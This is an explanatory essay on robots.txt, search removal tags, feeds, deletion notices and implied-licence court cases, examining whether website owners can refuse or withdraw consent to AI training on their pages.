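# Web syndication and crawler conventions, and whether consent to AI training can be withdrawn

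## Copies, consent and three ways of withdrawing it

Syndication is the republishing of web content beyond the site where it first appeared, often through a machine-readable feed. Crawling also copies content, but without any arrangement between the parties. A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically, for uses such as search engines, archives and AI training datasets. Since 1994 website owners have used robots.txt, a text file at a site's root, to ask crawlers to stay away from some or all of their pages. They have since added page tags, feeds and takedown requests, and they use all of these both to state a preference and to change it later. Most of these conventions developed around search engines, which keep a copy of a page for a while and send readers to the original. AI developers want the same pages to train models. Whether an owner can refuse this use, and whether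 a late refusal has any effect, depends on what happens to a page after a crawler fetches it.

### What happens to a page

To fetch a recipe from a personal blog, a crawler sends the blog's server an HTTP GET request, just as a browser does, and the server returns the page's code. The crawler's operator saves the page with everything else the crawler has collected, creating a stored crawl. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) calls Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive, the main source of web data for training AI models. Its November and December 2023 release alone held 3.35 billion pages, or 454 tebibytes of uncompressed content, according to *Between Copyright and Computer Science* (2024).

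A developer then filters a stored crawl, usually mixing in material from elsewhere, to make a training dataset. Many model makers start with Common Crawl and filter it for quality, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). A training algorithm uses the dataset to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. Finally, the developer builds the weights into a product, such as a chatbot.

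Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, divide the same journey into eight stages, which they call the generative-AI supply chain. They separate the stages because different companies can carry them out, and each company's choices have legal consequences. One firm may train a base model and another may fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for a particular job. *Tag Your Fish in the Broken Net* (2023) describes how web data keeps spreading after a model launches, as developers share the weights and other developers put the model's outputs into datasets for new models. The recipe can therefore influence a system whose makers never visited the blog.

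Grounding avoids most of this because it does not change the model's weights. A product retrieves pages while it is answering a question and feeds them to the model. A blogger who objects to training may not mind grounding, since the answer can at least link to the pages it draws on.

### Asking, blocking and licensing

An owner can try to control all this by asking, blocking or licensing, and people often conflate the three.

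Asking means publishing a preference signal, a machine-readable statement of how others may use the content. Recipients can ignore it. Keller and Thomson's *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (2026) is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main body for internet standards. It states that a recipient "has a choice whether to follow those preferences" and warns that preferences "are not a security mechanism". In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, published on 30 October 2026, OpenAI voluntarily undertook to honour a shared signal in robots.txt by which a site can refuse training to every participating AI provider at once. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic made similar promises the same week. The proposal has no official status at the IETF, as Cooper (2026) points out in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*,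 but backing from those four companies could make it the standard in practice.

Blocking means that the server refuses the request. A site can put its pages behind a paywall, or turn away particular network addresses and crawler names. This works without the cooperation of the crawler's operator, although a determined operator can come back under another name. Blocking can also affect a site's visibility in search. Participants at a September 2024 workshop held by the Internet Architecture Board, a sister body of the IETF, observed that many search engines also train AI models, so a publisher who blocks a crawler to keep out of training may vanish from search results too (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026, *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL*).

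A license is a contract in which the owner permits certain uses on certain terms, usually for money, and can sue if the other side breaks them. A contract generally overrides a machine-readable signal. In Keller and Thomson's draft, an agreement that permits a use is likely to apply even where a signal forbids it, so a newspaper can refuse everyone in robots.txt and still sell permission to one company.

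### What silence means

Most owners publish their work without asking crawlers to stay away, blocking them or licensing the work. Opt-in and opt-out are rules for how to treat work when its owner has said nothing. Under opt-in, nobody may use it until the owner agrees, while under opt-out, anyone may use it until the owner objects.

Copyright is in principle an opt-in system, as Nottingham and Krishnan note, but crawling has always been opt-out. A crawler that finds no robots.txt file treats the site as open. European Union copyright law also includes an opt-out, permitting text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content, unless the owner has refused by machine-readable means. Under Keller and Thomson's draft, if an owner has stated no preference, the recipient records it as "unknown", but the draft does not specify how to treat an unknown preference.

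Whether a site carries an AI opt-out depends heavily on the default. In October 2026 Lawenda crawled about 3.4 million sites under the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German country domains and looked at vendors that write robots.txt files for their customers. Where a vendor had turned on an AI opt-out by default, 60% to 95% of its sites carried one, compared with at most 2.1% where customers had to turn it on themselves. This was not a controlled experiment, because the vendors serve different customers, but customers' opinions about AI can hardly differ enough between vendors to explain the gap.

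An implied licence is permission that a court infers from an owner's conduct, without a written or spoken agreement. In US law, it is a defence to infringement. The accused person must show that the owner's conduct could reasonably be taken as consent.

In *Field v. Google Inc* (2006), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada, the plaintiff was Blake Field, a lawyer who had produced 51 short works in three days and put them on a free website. Field knew that Google would offer users its stored copies of the pages and that a tag would prevent this, but he left the tag off and sued. The judge held that he had consciously decided to permit the use, and that Google therefore had a licence. In *Implied Licenses in the Age of AI*, Pomerantz (2025) argues that courts may come to treat a missing training opt-out in the same way once such opt-outs become standard, though no major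 lawsuit had tested the idea when the article appeared. On Pomerantz's reading of the cases, the inference requires an owner who knew how to refuse and chose not to. That describes Field, but not a blogger who posted recipes in 2009, when there was no AI training opt-out to know about. Pomerantz also concedes that courts may hesitate because a search engine sends readers to the owner's site, while a trained model may compete with it.

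### Three forms of withdrawal

Withdrawing consent can mean three things, which differ greatly in strength. Suppose a printed magazine reprints a photograph with the photographer's permission, and the photographer later wants to withdraw that permission.

The weakest form of withdrawal stops only new copies. The magazine leaves the photograph out of later issues but goes on selling the back issues in its warehouse. A new robots.txt rule has the same effect on the web. A compliant crawler reads the file on its next visit and stops fetching, but last year's stored crawl is unchanged.

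Late refusals of this sort seem to be common. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined CommonPool, a training dataset of images and captions drawn from Common Crawl. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, respects robots.txt, so few sites in the dataset should have rules for it. Yet CCBot appeared in 353,000 of the robots.txt files that the researchers collected. They suspect that owners added the rules after Common Crawl had archived their pages, but there are other possible explanations. A rule that names CCBot may not block it completely, and Common Crawl stores the page on which an image appears, while the image itself may be on a different site with its own robots.txt. In any case, CommonPool's design makes the owner's position worse, because its users download the images afresh from the original sites and can do so under a name that a rule against CCBot does not cover.

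Deleting held copies goes further, because the magazine also pulps its unsold stock and wipes the scan from its computers. Issues in libraries and dentists' waiting rooms belong to other people, so the photographer would have to approach each owner separately.

Search engines have handled this form of withdrawal fairly well. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada found that Google kept its stored copies for roughly 14 to 20 days, and that it promptly removed the links to its copies of all Field's pages when it learned of his lawsuit. The law may also push search engines to honour withdrawal. The law firm Proskauer (2008) summarised *Parker v. Yahoo!*, a 2008 case in which a federal court in Pennsylvania found that a writer who had deliberately not used robots.txt had given search engines an implied licence. But nobody had paid for that licence, so the writer could end it, and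 might have done so by suing. The court added that if the search engines kept using their copies over his objection, that use might be direct infringement, but it did not decide the question.

Undoing past use is the strongest form of withdrawal. Suppose the magazine's art editor studied the photograph closely and has lit every cover the same way since. Pulping the old issues would not change that. To undo the use, the magazine would have to make its covers look as they would have if the editor had never seen the photograph, and nobody knows exactly how that would be.

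### Why training raises the stakes

A search index has a separate entry for each page, so the search engine can find and remove one entry without changing the others.

A model's weights contain no separate entry for each page that could be deleted. During training, the algorithm gives the model a passage, measures how badly the model predicted it, and adjusts a great many weights very slightly to improve its predictions. The next passage changes the same weights again, so each page's contribution is spread across numbers that every other page has also changed. Models sometimes reproduce a passage of their training text word for word, but even then there is no file inside the model to delete.

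It is also hard to know how much any one page affects a model. A single example may shape a model significantly or have a negligible effect, depending on the architecture, the training procedure and the rest of the data, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. For one recipe among billions of pages, the effect is probably negligible. If so, leaving it in does little harm, but a developer's claim to have removed it is also nearly impossible to check.

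The workshop that Nottingham and Krishnan report discussed the engineering side of the same problem. A model uses all of its weights for every task, so it cannot set aside the part that came from a particular site. An owner may accept training in general but write "no military uses" into a page's terms, and a general-purpose model cannot apply that condition. The developer can leave the page out or build a separate model for each combination of conditions, and neither option is very attractive. Owners also change their minds, but a model takes a long time to build and stays as it is. Some participants worried that this makes an opt-out system "stickier", because people who published before they had heard of language models expressed no preference, and developers may treat their pages as available.

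The sure way to undo a model's training on a page is to retrain the model without that page. Lee and colleagues note that some models take months and millions of dollars to train, which is why researchers have looked for cheaper ways to edit a trained model.

### Four questions

Mechanisms for refusing and withdrawing look alike from a distance. They come apart over four questions.

1. Who may speak for the content? Whoever runs the server controls robots.txt. On a social network that is the company, and the person who wrote a post may have no say. Keller and Thomson caution that a preference in robots.txt implies only that a server is its source. Often even the site's owner did not write the file, a situation that Lawenda calls delegated consent: a platform sets the signal on its users' behalf.
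2. Who holds the copies? The company that trains a model is often a different party from the one that crawled the page. An owner can win over the developer and still leave the stored crawl where any other developer can download it.
3. Does a withdrawal reach copies already made? A mechanism may stop new copies and do nothing else, or it may oblige holders to delete what they have. Very few even attempt to undo past use.
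4. What makes the holder comply? It may be courtesy, fear of bad publicity, a contract, a statute, or the plain fact that the server will not hand over the page. Where it is courtesy, the owner has little to go on. The participants in Nottingham and Krishnan's account complained most of all that they had no means of monitoring whether AI companies followed stated preferences, and some of them thought the resulting distrust was the main reason that so many sites had begun to block AI crawlers outright.

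## Robots.txt and search removal tags

Robots.txt has always depended on crawlers' operators choosing to follow it. Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994, while running a web server at Nexor, a British company. The web then had so few crawlers that he could keep a list of every known one and reasonably hope to persuade the people who wrote them to cooperate.

### Sparing the servers

The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), the original robots.txt specification, describes problems that crawlers, then called robots, were causing. Some swamped servers with rapid-fire requests or fetched the same files repeatedly. Others went into places unsuitable for a machine, such as endless trees of generated pages or scripts that cast a vote each time a crawler requested them.

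In *Important*, a message sent to a mailing list for web developers on 25 February, Koster (1994) proposed a standard that would let server maintainers tell robots which parts of a server to leave alone. It required no change to servers or browsers, and the major robot writers already liked the idea. Most robot authors agreed on a text by 30 June. A few days later, in *ANNOUNCE*, Koster (1994) reported that most robots in operation followed the standard or soon would.

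The agreement did not stop careless programmers. In 1995, when the standard was nearly a year old, a robot crashed Koster's server by sending it 170 requests in a row, he wrote on The Web Robots Pages, his website about crawlers.

Koster wanted to protect servers from load, and that purpose still limits what the protocol can do. An administrator can use a rule to ask crawlers not to fetch a path, but not to restrict what operators do with fetched pages or to ask anyone to delete a copy. Koster also acknowledged in the 1994 text that the standard was "not enforced by anybody" and that only a server's administrator could maintain the file, because one file covered the whole server. Other people who kept documents there had no say unless the administrator gave them one.

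The protocol remained an informal agreement for 25 years, and developers interpreted it in somewhat different ways, as Google acknowledged in *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) when it set out to make the protocol an official internet standard. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022), which the IETF published as RFC 9309, kept Koster's method and added an exact grammar and instructions for errors and caching. Koster's three co-authors all worked at Google. The IETF lists the document as a Proposed Standard, the first level of its standards track.

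### How a crawler reads the file

A compliant crawler requests robots.txt, a file at the top level of a site, before it requests anything else. The file is divided into groups, each with one or more User-agent lines that name crawlers, followed by Allow and Disallow rules that name paths. User-agent lines now also name AI companies' crawlers.

The crawler looks for groups with its name, ignoring capitalization, and combines them if there are several. If it finds none, it uses the group named with an asterisk. If there is no asterisk group either, no rules apply.

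The crawler compares each rule in its group with the path of the address it wants to fetch, starting from the path's first character. If several rules match, the longest one applies, wherever it appears in the file. If an Allow rule and a Disallow rule are equivalent, the crawler should follow the Allow rule. If no rule matches, it may fetch the page.

Suppose that the recipe blogger publishes these six lines:

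```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /recipes/
Allow: /recipes/bread/
Disallow: /recipes/bread/family.html
```

ExampleBot and the other crawlers come to different results for the same pages:

| Page | ExampleBot | Any other crawler |
|---|---|---|
| /recipes/soup.html | No: only the 9-character Disallow matches | Yes |
| /recipes/bread/rye.html | Yes: the 15-character Allow beats the 9-character Disallow | Yes |
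| /recipes/bread/family.html | No: the 26-character Disallow beats both shorter rules | Yes |
| /drafts/soup.html | Yes: no rule in its own group matches | No |

The last row may surprise the blogger, who probably meant to keep every crawler out of the drafts. A crawler with its own group ignores the asterisk group, so the blogger has to repeat the drafts rule in ExampleBot's group.

The 1994 text defined Disallow but not Allow, and it required robots to ignore any line they did not recognise. A crawler that followed it exactly would therefore skip the Allow line and not fetch the rye bread page.

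A crawler may reuse a saved copy of robots.txt, but Koster and colleagues say it should not rely on a copy more than 24 hours old. A new refusal should therefore reach a compliant crawler within about a day.

If a crawler requests robots.txt and the server returns an error in the 400s, such as "not found", the crawler may fetch anything on the site. A blogger who deletes the file by accident therefore opens the whole site to crawlers. If the server itself fails and returns an error in the 500s, the crawler must assume that the whole site is off limits. If the failure lasts a reasonably long time, for which the standard gives 30 days as an example, the crawler may treat the file as missing or keep using an old copy.

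The standard also states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization". The file does not block a crawler that ignores them, and it may even help that crawler, because anyone can read robots.txt and learn, for example, that a drafts folder exists. Koster and colleagues advise site owners who need to control access to use a security measure such as a password.

### Why search engines went along

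Search engines had little to lose by complying. Illyes (2024) writes in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol* that they adopted it to help website owners manage their servers. Illyes works for Google, so this is a search company's account of its own motives. It is probably true, though perhaps incomplete, because a crawler that crashes a site can't get pages from it.

The larger reason was that search engines sent readers to the sites they copied, and most owners were happy with the exchange. An old programming guide from O'Reilly, a technical publisher, describes crawling as the way sites get into search engines and attract customers. Search engines lost little by leaving one site out of an index of billions of pages, so they could easily honour refusals. A site that refused lost its visitors from search, so refusals were fairly rare among sites that had something to sell.

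Some publishers wanted more options than appearing in search results or being left out. In 2006 the World Association of Newspapers, the European Publishers Council and the International Publishers Association backed the Automated Content Access Protocol (ACAP), which extended robots.txt so that publishers could state detailed permissions that crawlers could follow automatically. Its first version was ready in November 2007.

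No major search engine adopted the Automated Content Access Protocol (ACAP). Only Exalead, a small search engine, confirmed that it would. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, said in March 2008 that ACAP did not fit the way Google's systems worked, and Google, Yahoo and Microsoft's MSN later reaffirmed their support for robots.txt.

Schmidt's objection was technical, but search engines also had little incentive to adopt ACAP, which would have given them more conditions to obey and nothing in return. Some observers also worried that permissions written in legal terms would lead to lawsuits when a search engine broke them. The publishers could have used robots.txt to shut out any search engine that refused ACAP, but they would have lost the traffic it sent them. A preference signal that burdens its recipients needs some pressure behind it, and the publishers could apply very little.

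### Taking a page out of the index

Site owners use robots.txt to control fetching and tags in a page's code to control what a search engine shows. Someone who cannot edit robots.txt can often still edit a page, so tags let some of the people excluded by Koster's single-file design state their preferences.

The main tag is noindex. According to Google's *Block Search indexing with noindex*, Google drops a page from its search results entirely when its crawler, Googlebot, next fetches the page and finds the tag, even if other sites link to it. PDFs and images can't contain the tag, so the server can send the same instruction in an X-Robots-Tag header, a line that accompanies the file.

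Google used to show a "Cached" link beside many results, which opened its stored copy of the page. The noarchive tag removed that link but left the page in the results. Google has since discontinued cached links, and its *Robots meta tag, data-nosnippet, and X-Robots-Tag specifications* lists noarchive among the rules it now ignores.

The unavailable_after rule lets an owner set an expiry date when publishing a page. After that date, Google stops showing the page in search results and visits it much less often. The rule did not remove pages completely when Google introduced it in 2007, and Search Engine Land's *More Info On Google’s Unavailable After Meta Tag* told owners who wanted full removal, including the cached copy, to use Google's removal tool.

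Google's older nosnippet tag, which stops it from showing an extract of a page, now also stops it from using the page as a direct input to AI Overviews and AI Mode, its AI-written answers. This restriction applies to grounding but not training, so a blogger who objects to training needs a different control. A related rule, max-snippet, limits the length of the extract, but Google does not apply the limit where the publisher has separately given permission, for example in a licence agreement.

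All these tags take effect only when the crawler next visits the page, which may take months if the page is unimportant. For faster removal, an owner can use the tool described in Google's *Removals and SafeSearch reports tool*, which usually processes a request within a day. The tool hides a page from Google's search results for about six months but does not stop Google from crawling it. To make the removal permanent, the owner must also delete the page, put it behind a password or add noindex. Only the site's verified owner can use this tool, but anyone can use a second tool to report a result whose page has disappeared or changed.

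Each request covers either the exact address the owner enters or every address that starts with a given prefix. A forum post may be reachable at several addresses, and the owner has to find them all. These requests do not affect other search engines.

### How a blocked page stays listed

An owner who wants a page removed from Google's search results can't rely on a noindex tag if robots.txt also disallows the page. Googlebot obeys the Disallow rule and does not fetch the page, so it never finds the tag.

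A page blocked by robots.txt can stay in Google's search results. Google's *Introduction to robots.txt* warns that Google may find the page's address through links on other sites and list it without a description. Search Engine Journal's *Google Explains Why URLs Blocked By Robots.txt Can Still Be Indexed* reports that one site owner's account showed more than 51,000 blocked addresses as indexed. John Mueller of Google answered that this was not necessarily a problem. It may not be for an owner who only wants to save server capacity, but it would be for someone trying to hide a page with an embarrassing title.

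The remedy is to lift the robots.txt block so that Googlebot can read the noindex tag. Search Engine Journal also reports that Google once considered honouring a noindex line in robots.txt, which would have let owners block crawling and listing together, but decided against it.

### Why withdrawal works for an index

Google updates a page's entry in its index each time Googlebot returns to the page. If the page now carries a noindex rule, or the server reports that the page is gone, Google removes the entry. The owner does not have to prove anything or find out who holds the copy, because Googlebot revisits the page automatically.

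Withdrawing a page through robots.txt or a removal tag depends on the crawler coming back. Search engines revisit pages because stale results annoy their users, and they find the withdrawal when they update their copies. An archive that keeps old versions on purpose has no reason to overwrite them, and the Internet Archive announced in 2017 that it would stop following robots.txt. A model's developer may never look at the page again after training.

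### Field: a missing tag as permission

Search engines' opt-outs also changed how courts interpreted an owner's failure to object. Blake Field, a lawyer, sued Google for $2.55 million over its stored copies of his pages and lost, partly because he had left off the noarchive tag even though he knew what it did. He had also written a robots.txt file that allowed every crawler, because he wanted search engines to list his site.

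Besides finding an implied licence, the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada ruled for Google on several other grounds. It held that the user who clicked a cached link made the copy, so Google had not directly infringed. It also held that Field was estopped, meaning that he could not sue over conduct that his silence had led Google to think acceptable. Google would not have shown the links had it known his wishes, which strengthened its estoppel defence.

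The fourth ground was fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. The court noted that owners could disable cached links in seconds. Because the owners of billions of pages had left them enabled, it inferred that they did not see the cache as a substitute for their sites. That inference is weak because owners who have never heard of a tag also don't use it, and the Central European sites in Lawenda's crawl show how rarely people turn on an opt-out themselves.

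The ruling is narrow because Field objected only to the copies that users obtained through cached links, not to Googlebot's original copying or Google's storage of the copies. The court therefore did not need to decide whether an owner who leaves off a tag licenses a crawler to copy pages for some other purpose.

Drawing on *Field*, a legal memo from the Association of Research Libraries (ARL, 2007) advised libraries that their defences for archiving websites would be strongest for sites without a noarchive tag. But both *Field* and the later *Parker* decision come from federal trial courts, whose rulings do not bind other courts. In 2013, another such court refused to infer a licence from the Associated Press's failure to use robots.txt.

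### Parker: does suing end the permission?

Gordon Roy Parker, who published his books free on his own website, sued Yahoo and Microsoft over their cached copies. His complaint conceded that both companies offered opt-outs he had not used, but he argued that a copyright notice on his site was warning enough. McLaughlin (2008), in *Parker v. Yahoo!, Inc. et al*, disagreed and found an implied licence on the complaint alone. The judge added that Field's motive for suing did not affect the licence, since the test is how the owner's conduct looked to the other side.

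But Parker said that the companies had kept showing his works after he sued, and Judge McLaughlin let that part of the claim survive. Several appeals courts had held that an owner can revoke an implied licence if the other party gave nothing of value for it, and one of them, the Fifth Circuit, had held that filing a lawsuit may itself revoke it. McLaughlin cited these decisions but left the question open because the defendants had not briefed it. Although *Parker* is good authority that silence can create a licence, it therefore gives much weaker support for the view that a lawsuit ends one.

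The condition about value matters because search engines send owners visitors. McLaughlin did not consider whether those visitors count as value. If they do, an owner who has received years of search traffic might find the permission harder to withdraw. Even if they don't, revocation would apply only from the day of the objection, since the licence covered the earlier display. Parker could at best have forced the companies to stop showing the copies they held.

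In a later brief in the same case, Microsoft agreed that the court had left the question undecided. It pointed out that Parker had never contacted the company before suing. It argued that he should have used the takedown procedure in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act instead of bypassing it with a lawsuit. Under that US statute, a copyright owner can notify a service that it holds infringing material.

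## Feeds, aggregators and deletion notices

Search engines collect pages on their own initiative, but a publisher who offers a feed invites other people's software to collect them. A feed is a file that lists a site's recent items in a form that programs can read. The main formats are RSS ("Really Simple Syndication") and Atom. According to *Atom Format* (Nottingham and Sayre, 2005), Atom is mainly meant for syndicating weblogs and headlines to other websites and directly to the programs people use to read them.

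### How a feed spreads copies

When a recipe blogger posts a soup recipe, the blogging software adds an item to the site's feed with a title, a link and some text. Feed readers, which people use to follow many sites at once, request the feed periodically and save whatever is new. Aggregators do the same with thousands of feeds and present the results to their own customers. Each then has its own copy of the recipe, and the blogger may not know that most of these copies exist.

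The ttl ("time to live") field in RSS gives the number of minutes for which a program can cache a feed before refreshing it, according to the RSS Advisory Board's *RSS 2.0 Specification*. If the value is 60, a feed reader should check back after an hour, but it need not discard anything it has saved.

The blogger also chooses whether the feed carries the full text or an excerpt. Full text is convenient for subscribers, while an excerpt brings them to the site. Spammers used to republish other people's feeds, and publishers responded by truncating them, according to Plagiarism Today's *11th Circuit* (2021). Truncation protects against copying without anyone's cooperation, because an aggregator can't copy text that isn't in the feed.

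RSS feeds can also include a copyright statement for the whole feed, and Atom has a rights element, but both are written for people to read. *Atom License Extension* (Snell, 2007) added a link to a licence that a program could recognise, such as a Creative Commons licence. An entry without its own licence can inherit the feed's. Publishers commonly attached licences to their feeds, but Snell acknowledged that very few feed readers used them. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a recent standard for stating terms to AI companies, also uses licences that programs can read.

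### When an item leaves the feed

Most feeds list only the newest items, so a blogger's soup recipe drops off after enough newer posts. It also drops off if the blogger deletes it, so a feed reader can't treat a missing item as a deleted one.

Snell (2012), in *The Atom "deleted-entry" Element*, which the IETF published as RFC 6721, proposed an explicit notice. To withdraw the soup recipe, the blogger's software would add this to the feed:

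```
<at:deleted-entry
    ref="tag:example.org,2026:/soup"
    when="2026-12-01T09:00:00Z"/>
```

The ref value is the recipe's permanent identifier, and the when value is the time of removal. The publisher can also state who removed the entry and why. If the feed contains both the recipe and its deletion notice, the program compares the time of removal with the recipe's last update. If the removal came at the same time or later, the program should ignore the recipe. If the update came later, the blogger has put the recipe back, and the program should ignore the notice.

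These notices do not oblige a feed reader to erase a copy it has already saved. Snell calls the element "advisory in nature only" and warns that an aggregator may ignore it. An attacker could also publish a false notice under another feed's identifiers and make someone else's articles disappear, so Snell advises programs to ignore notices about entries that never appeared in the same feed and to verify where the feed came from.

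Atom's deleted-entry element is a Proposed Standard, but there seem to be no published counts of how many feeds or feed readers use it. SuikaWiki's *RFC 6721* records one clear case of reuse, in the Atom format of OData, a protocol for exchanging data between applications. RSS 2.0 has no equivalent. Aggregators had little reason to process deletion notices, because publishers could not penalise them for keeping an item and their customers were unlikely to complain about extra items.

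### Does a feed license republication?

Since publishers set up feeds so that other programs can copy their work, an aggregator might reasonably think it has permission to republish the contents. The Eleventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court whose rulings bind the trial courts in its region, considered that argument in *Midlevelu, LLC v. ACI Information Group* (2021).

MidlevelU ran a free blog for nurse practitioners and physician assistants to attract customers to its paid courses. Its feed carried the full text of every article. ACI Information Group, which the court calls Newstex, subscribed to the feed from 2015 to 2017 and used it in the Scholarly Blog Index, a product for academic libraries. Each entry had a summary written by software and a link to the original. Paying subscribers could also open the original page in a window inside the Index, without visiting MidlevelU's site.

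Erin Tolbert, MidlevelU's founder, found 823 entries from the blog in the Index. On 7 March 2017 the company demanded their removal, and Newstex took them down the same day. A few months later Tolbert searched again and found that university libraries, which were Newstex customers, still listed entries for the articles in their own repositories. At least one library told its subscribers that they could read the full text on ACI's site.

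MidlevelU sued Newstex in 2018. Newstex argued that a full-text feed without restrictions was an implied licence, and pointed out that the site's code also allowed any search engine to copy and archive its pages. The trial judge rejected the defence without putting it to the jury, which then found that Newstex had wilfully infringed 43 articles.

On appeal, the Eleventh Circuit said that the trial judge had used too narrow a test, under which only a work made at someone's request could carry an implied licence. An owner's conduct can show permission in other ways, but Newstex had not proved any such permission. The site's openness to crawlers was irrelevant because Newstex had collected the articles through the feed, and permission for one means of access does not cover another. The evidence about the feed concerned only people reading articles in feed readers, and permission for that use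 does not cover every other use.

The ruling depends heavily on what Newstex failed to prove. It offered no evidence that other sites republished articles from feeds, or that MidlevelU knew of such a practice and accepted it. The trial judge excluded testimony from its chief technology officer that publishers with feeds are widely understood to welcome redistribution, because Newstex had not disclosed him as an expert in time. A defendant with better evidence might get the question of an implied licence to a jury. *More Confirmation That RSS Feeds Aren't Just "Really Simple Stealing"*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, concluded that the decision did not definitively settle the scope of any licence from a full-text feed. An earlier post on the blog noted that an Israeli court had found such a licence in 2013. Plagiarism Today's view that the decision is probably the final word on feeds and implied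 licences seems too strong.

There is also an argument in favor of aggregators. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2020), a digital-rights group, warned the Eleventh Circuit that the trial court's ruling could create unexpected legal risks. Aggregators ordinarily use feeds to gather titles, abstracts and sometimes full articles, and many people use feeds without knowing it. The broader test can allow these uses if an aggregator shows that publishers accept them. An AI developer that trained on full-text feeds would presumably need to show that publishers accept training.

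MidlevelU won $202,500, or $7,500 for each of 27 articles, which were a small fraction of those Newstex had copied. MidlevelU had registered only its 50 most recent articles with the US Copyright Office. Statutory damages do not require proof of loss, but under US law an owner generally cannot claim them for infringement that began before registration, unless the owner registered within three months of publication. The recipe blogger, who has probably never registered anything, would have to prove actual harm. MidlevelU had no evidence that it had lost any readers.

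### Meltwater and the missing robots.txt rule

Meltwater, a media-monitoring company, used crawlers instead of feeds, and argued that publishers had permitted this by not using robots.txt. It scanned about 162,000 news sites a day and sent its subscribers excerpts of articles that matched their keywords. Each excerpt usually included up to 300 characters from the article's opening and a shorter passage around the keyword. The Associated Press (AP), a news cooperative that sold Meltwater's competitors licences for similar uses, sued Meltwater over 33 articles.

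AP's articles appeared mostly on the websites of newspapers and other licensees. Meltwater argued that AP had granted it an implied licence by not requiring those sites to exclude crawlers. Judge Denise Cote of the Southern District of New York rejected this argument in *The Associated Press v. Meltwater U.S. Holdings, Inc* (2013) because it would have made copyright owners responsible for preventing unauthorised copying, when the copier has to show permission. It would also have licensed every crawler, whatever its operator did with the pages, and Meltwater had no evidence that a site could use robots.txt to specify which uses it allowed.

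Cote also pointed out that under such a system, every site carrying AP's articles would have to edit its robots.txt file whenever AP changed the list of companies it licensed to crawl them. A site that instead named only unwelcome crawlers would need an accurate list of every crawler on the web. Even that might not have stopped Meltwater, which reserved the right to ignore an exclusion that named it.

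Meltwater relied on *Field* and *Parker*, the two cases where courts had found implied licences for search engines' cached copies. Cote answered that the owners in those cases knew the search engines would obey a noarchive tag and remove a cached copy on request. Meltwater had promised to do neither. On this reasoning, silence is better evidence of consent when the copier offers a way to refuse and honours refusals. This somewhat supports Pomerantz's argument about missing training opt-outs.

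Meltwater also complained that AP had never objected before suing. Cote held that AP had no duty to speak, and that Meltwater had plenty of warning. Many of the licensees' sites had terms prohibiting commercial use, and in 2007 AP had sued one of Meltwater's competitors over similar copying.

Techdirt's *Sorry Fair Use, Court Says News Clipping Service Infringes On AP Copyrights* criticised the ruling as a threat to search engines, which also copy whole pages from sites that have not blocked them. Cote answered that a crawler making fair use of a page doesn't need a licence, and she assumed for the purposes of the case that search engines transform what they copy. But under that reasoning, a search engine that can't show an implied licence has to rely on fair use.

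AP also asked for an order requiring Meltwater to delete all AP material from its database and computers. Although AP had established infringement, Cote did not rule on this request and invited further argument. Meltwater argued that AP had waited too long to sue, and Cote said that proof of this might bar the deletion order, but not damages or an order against future copying.

### X's deletion duty

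X, formerly Twitter, has the most developed system for deleting copies of posts that others hold, and it relies on contracts. Companies and researchers must accept X's terms before their programs can request posts through its API. X's *Developer Agreement* (2025) requires them to make "all reasonable efforts" to delete their copy of a post as soon as possible if the post disappears from X or its author makes it private. The same duty applies when a post is edited or its location data is removed. A 2017 version of Twitter's *Developer Policy* had much the same rule.

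The agreement also sets a 24-hour deadline, which runs from a written request by X or the post's author. X's plain-language guide for developers gives 24 hours for any content that X has suspended or removed, without mentioning a request. The agreement is the binding text, and it is unclear whether an automatic notice counts as a written request under its terms. If it does not, a developer who receives a notice must act as soon as possible but has no fixed deadline.

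X sends notices in near real time to customers with Enterprise access, through one stream for posts and another for accounts. A message about a post may report a deletion, an edit or a block in a particular country. The messages identify posts and users only by number, so a company that saved the text without the numbers can't tell which copy to delete. When a user deletes an account, the company has to find every post by that user. X sends notices for the individual posts only 30 days later, because the user may restore the account before then. X also warns that it does not always send a notice for every repost of a deleted post, so companies should store the original post's number with each repost.

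Developers can also check their copies in bulk. They upload a file of up to about five million post IDs, and X returns those that need action, with an instruction to delete the copy, fetch the edited version or remove its location data. Developers can keep their copies of the other posts unchanged. X recommends running this check daily or weekly. Checking a large collection may take longer than that, because a developer can run only one check of posts at a time and each can take up to 36 hours. A company with 50 million posts would need at least ten checks, which would take 15 days in the worst case, although a file of recent posts typically takes less than an hour.

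Deletion notices do not automatically reach people who received the data from someone else. X deals with this by restricting what developers can pass on. Under X's *Developer Policy*, a developer who shares a dataset must normally share only post IDs, and everyone who receives it must first accept X's terms. The recipients then "rehydrate" the dataset by requesting the full posts from X. Posts that users have deleted by then are missing, and nobody has to send a notice about them. The drawback for researchers is that two teams that rehydrate the same list a year apart will get different data.

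X makes exceptions for sharing full posts in small quantities, but its pages give different limits. The policy allows 500 a day for each person using a service, while X's *Restricted Use Cases* allows 50,000 a day for each recipient. Recipients of full posts have the same duty to delete as the original developer, but they may never learn that an author has deleted a post unless they have their own access to X's data.

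To enforce its rules, X can audit a developer once a year, or more often if it has reasonable cause, and can cut off access. A developer whose agreement ends must delete everything and, if X asks, supply evidence within ten business days. Some holders comply even though their customers lose archived material. CivicPlus archives social media for public bodies. According to its *User Privacy Restrictions On X (Twitter) Content FAQs*, it removes other people's posts from its customers' archives when the authors delete them or make them private, but keeps the customers' own posts.

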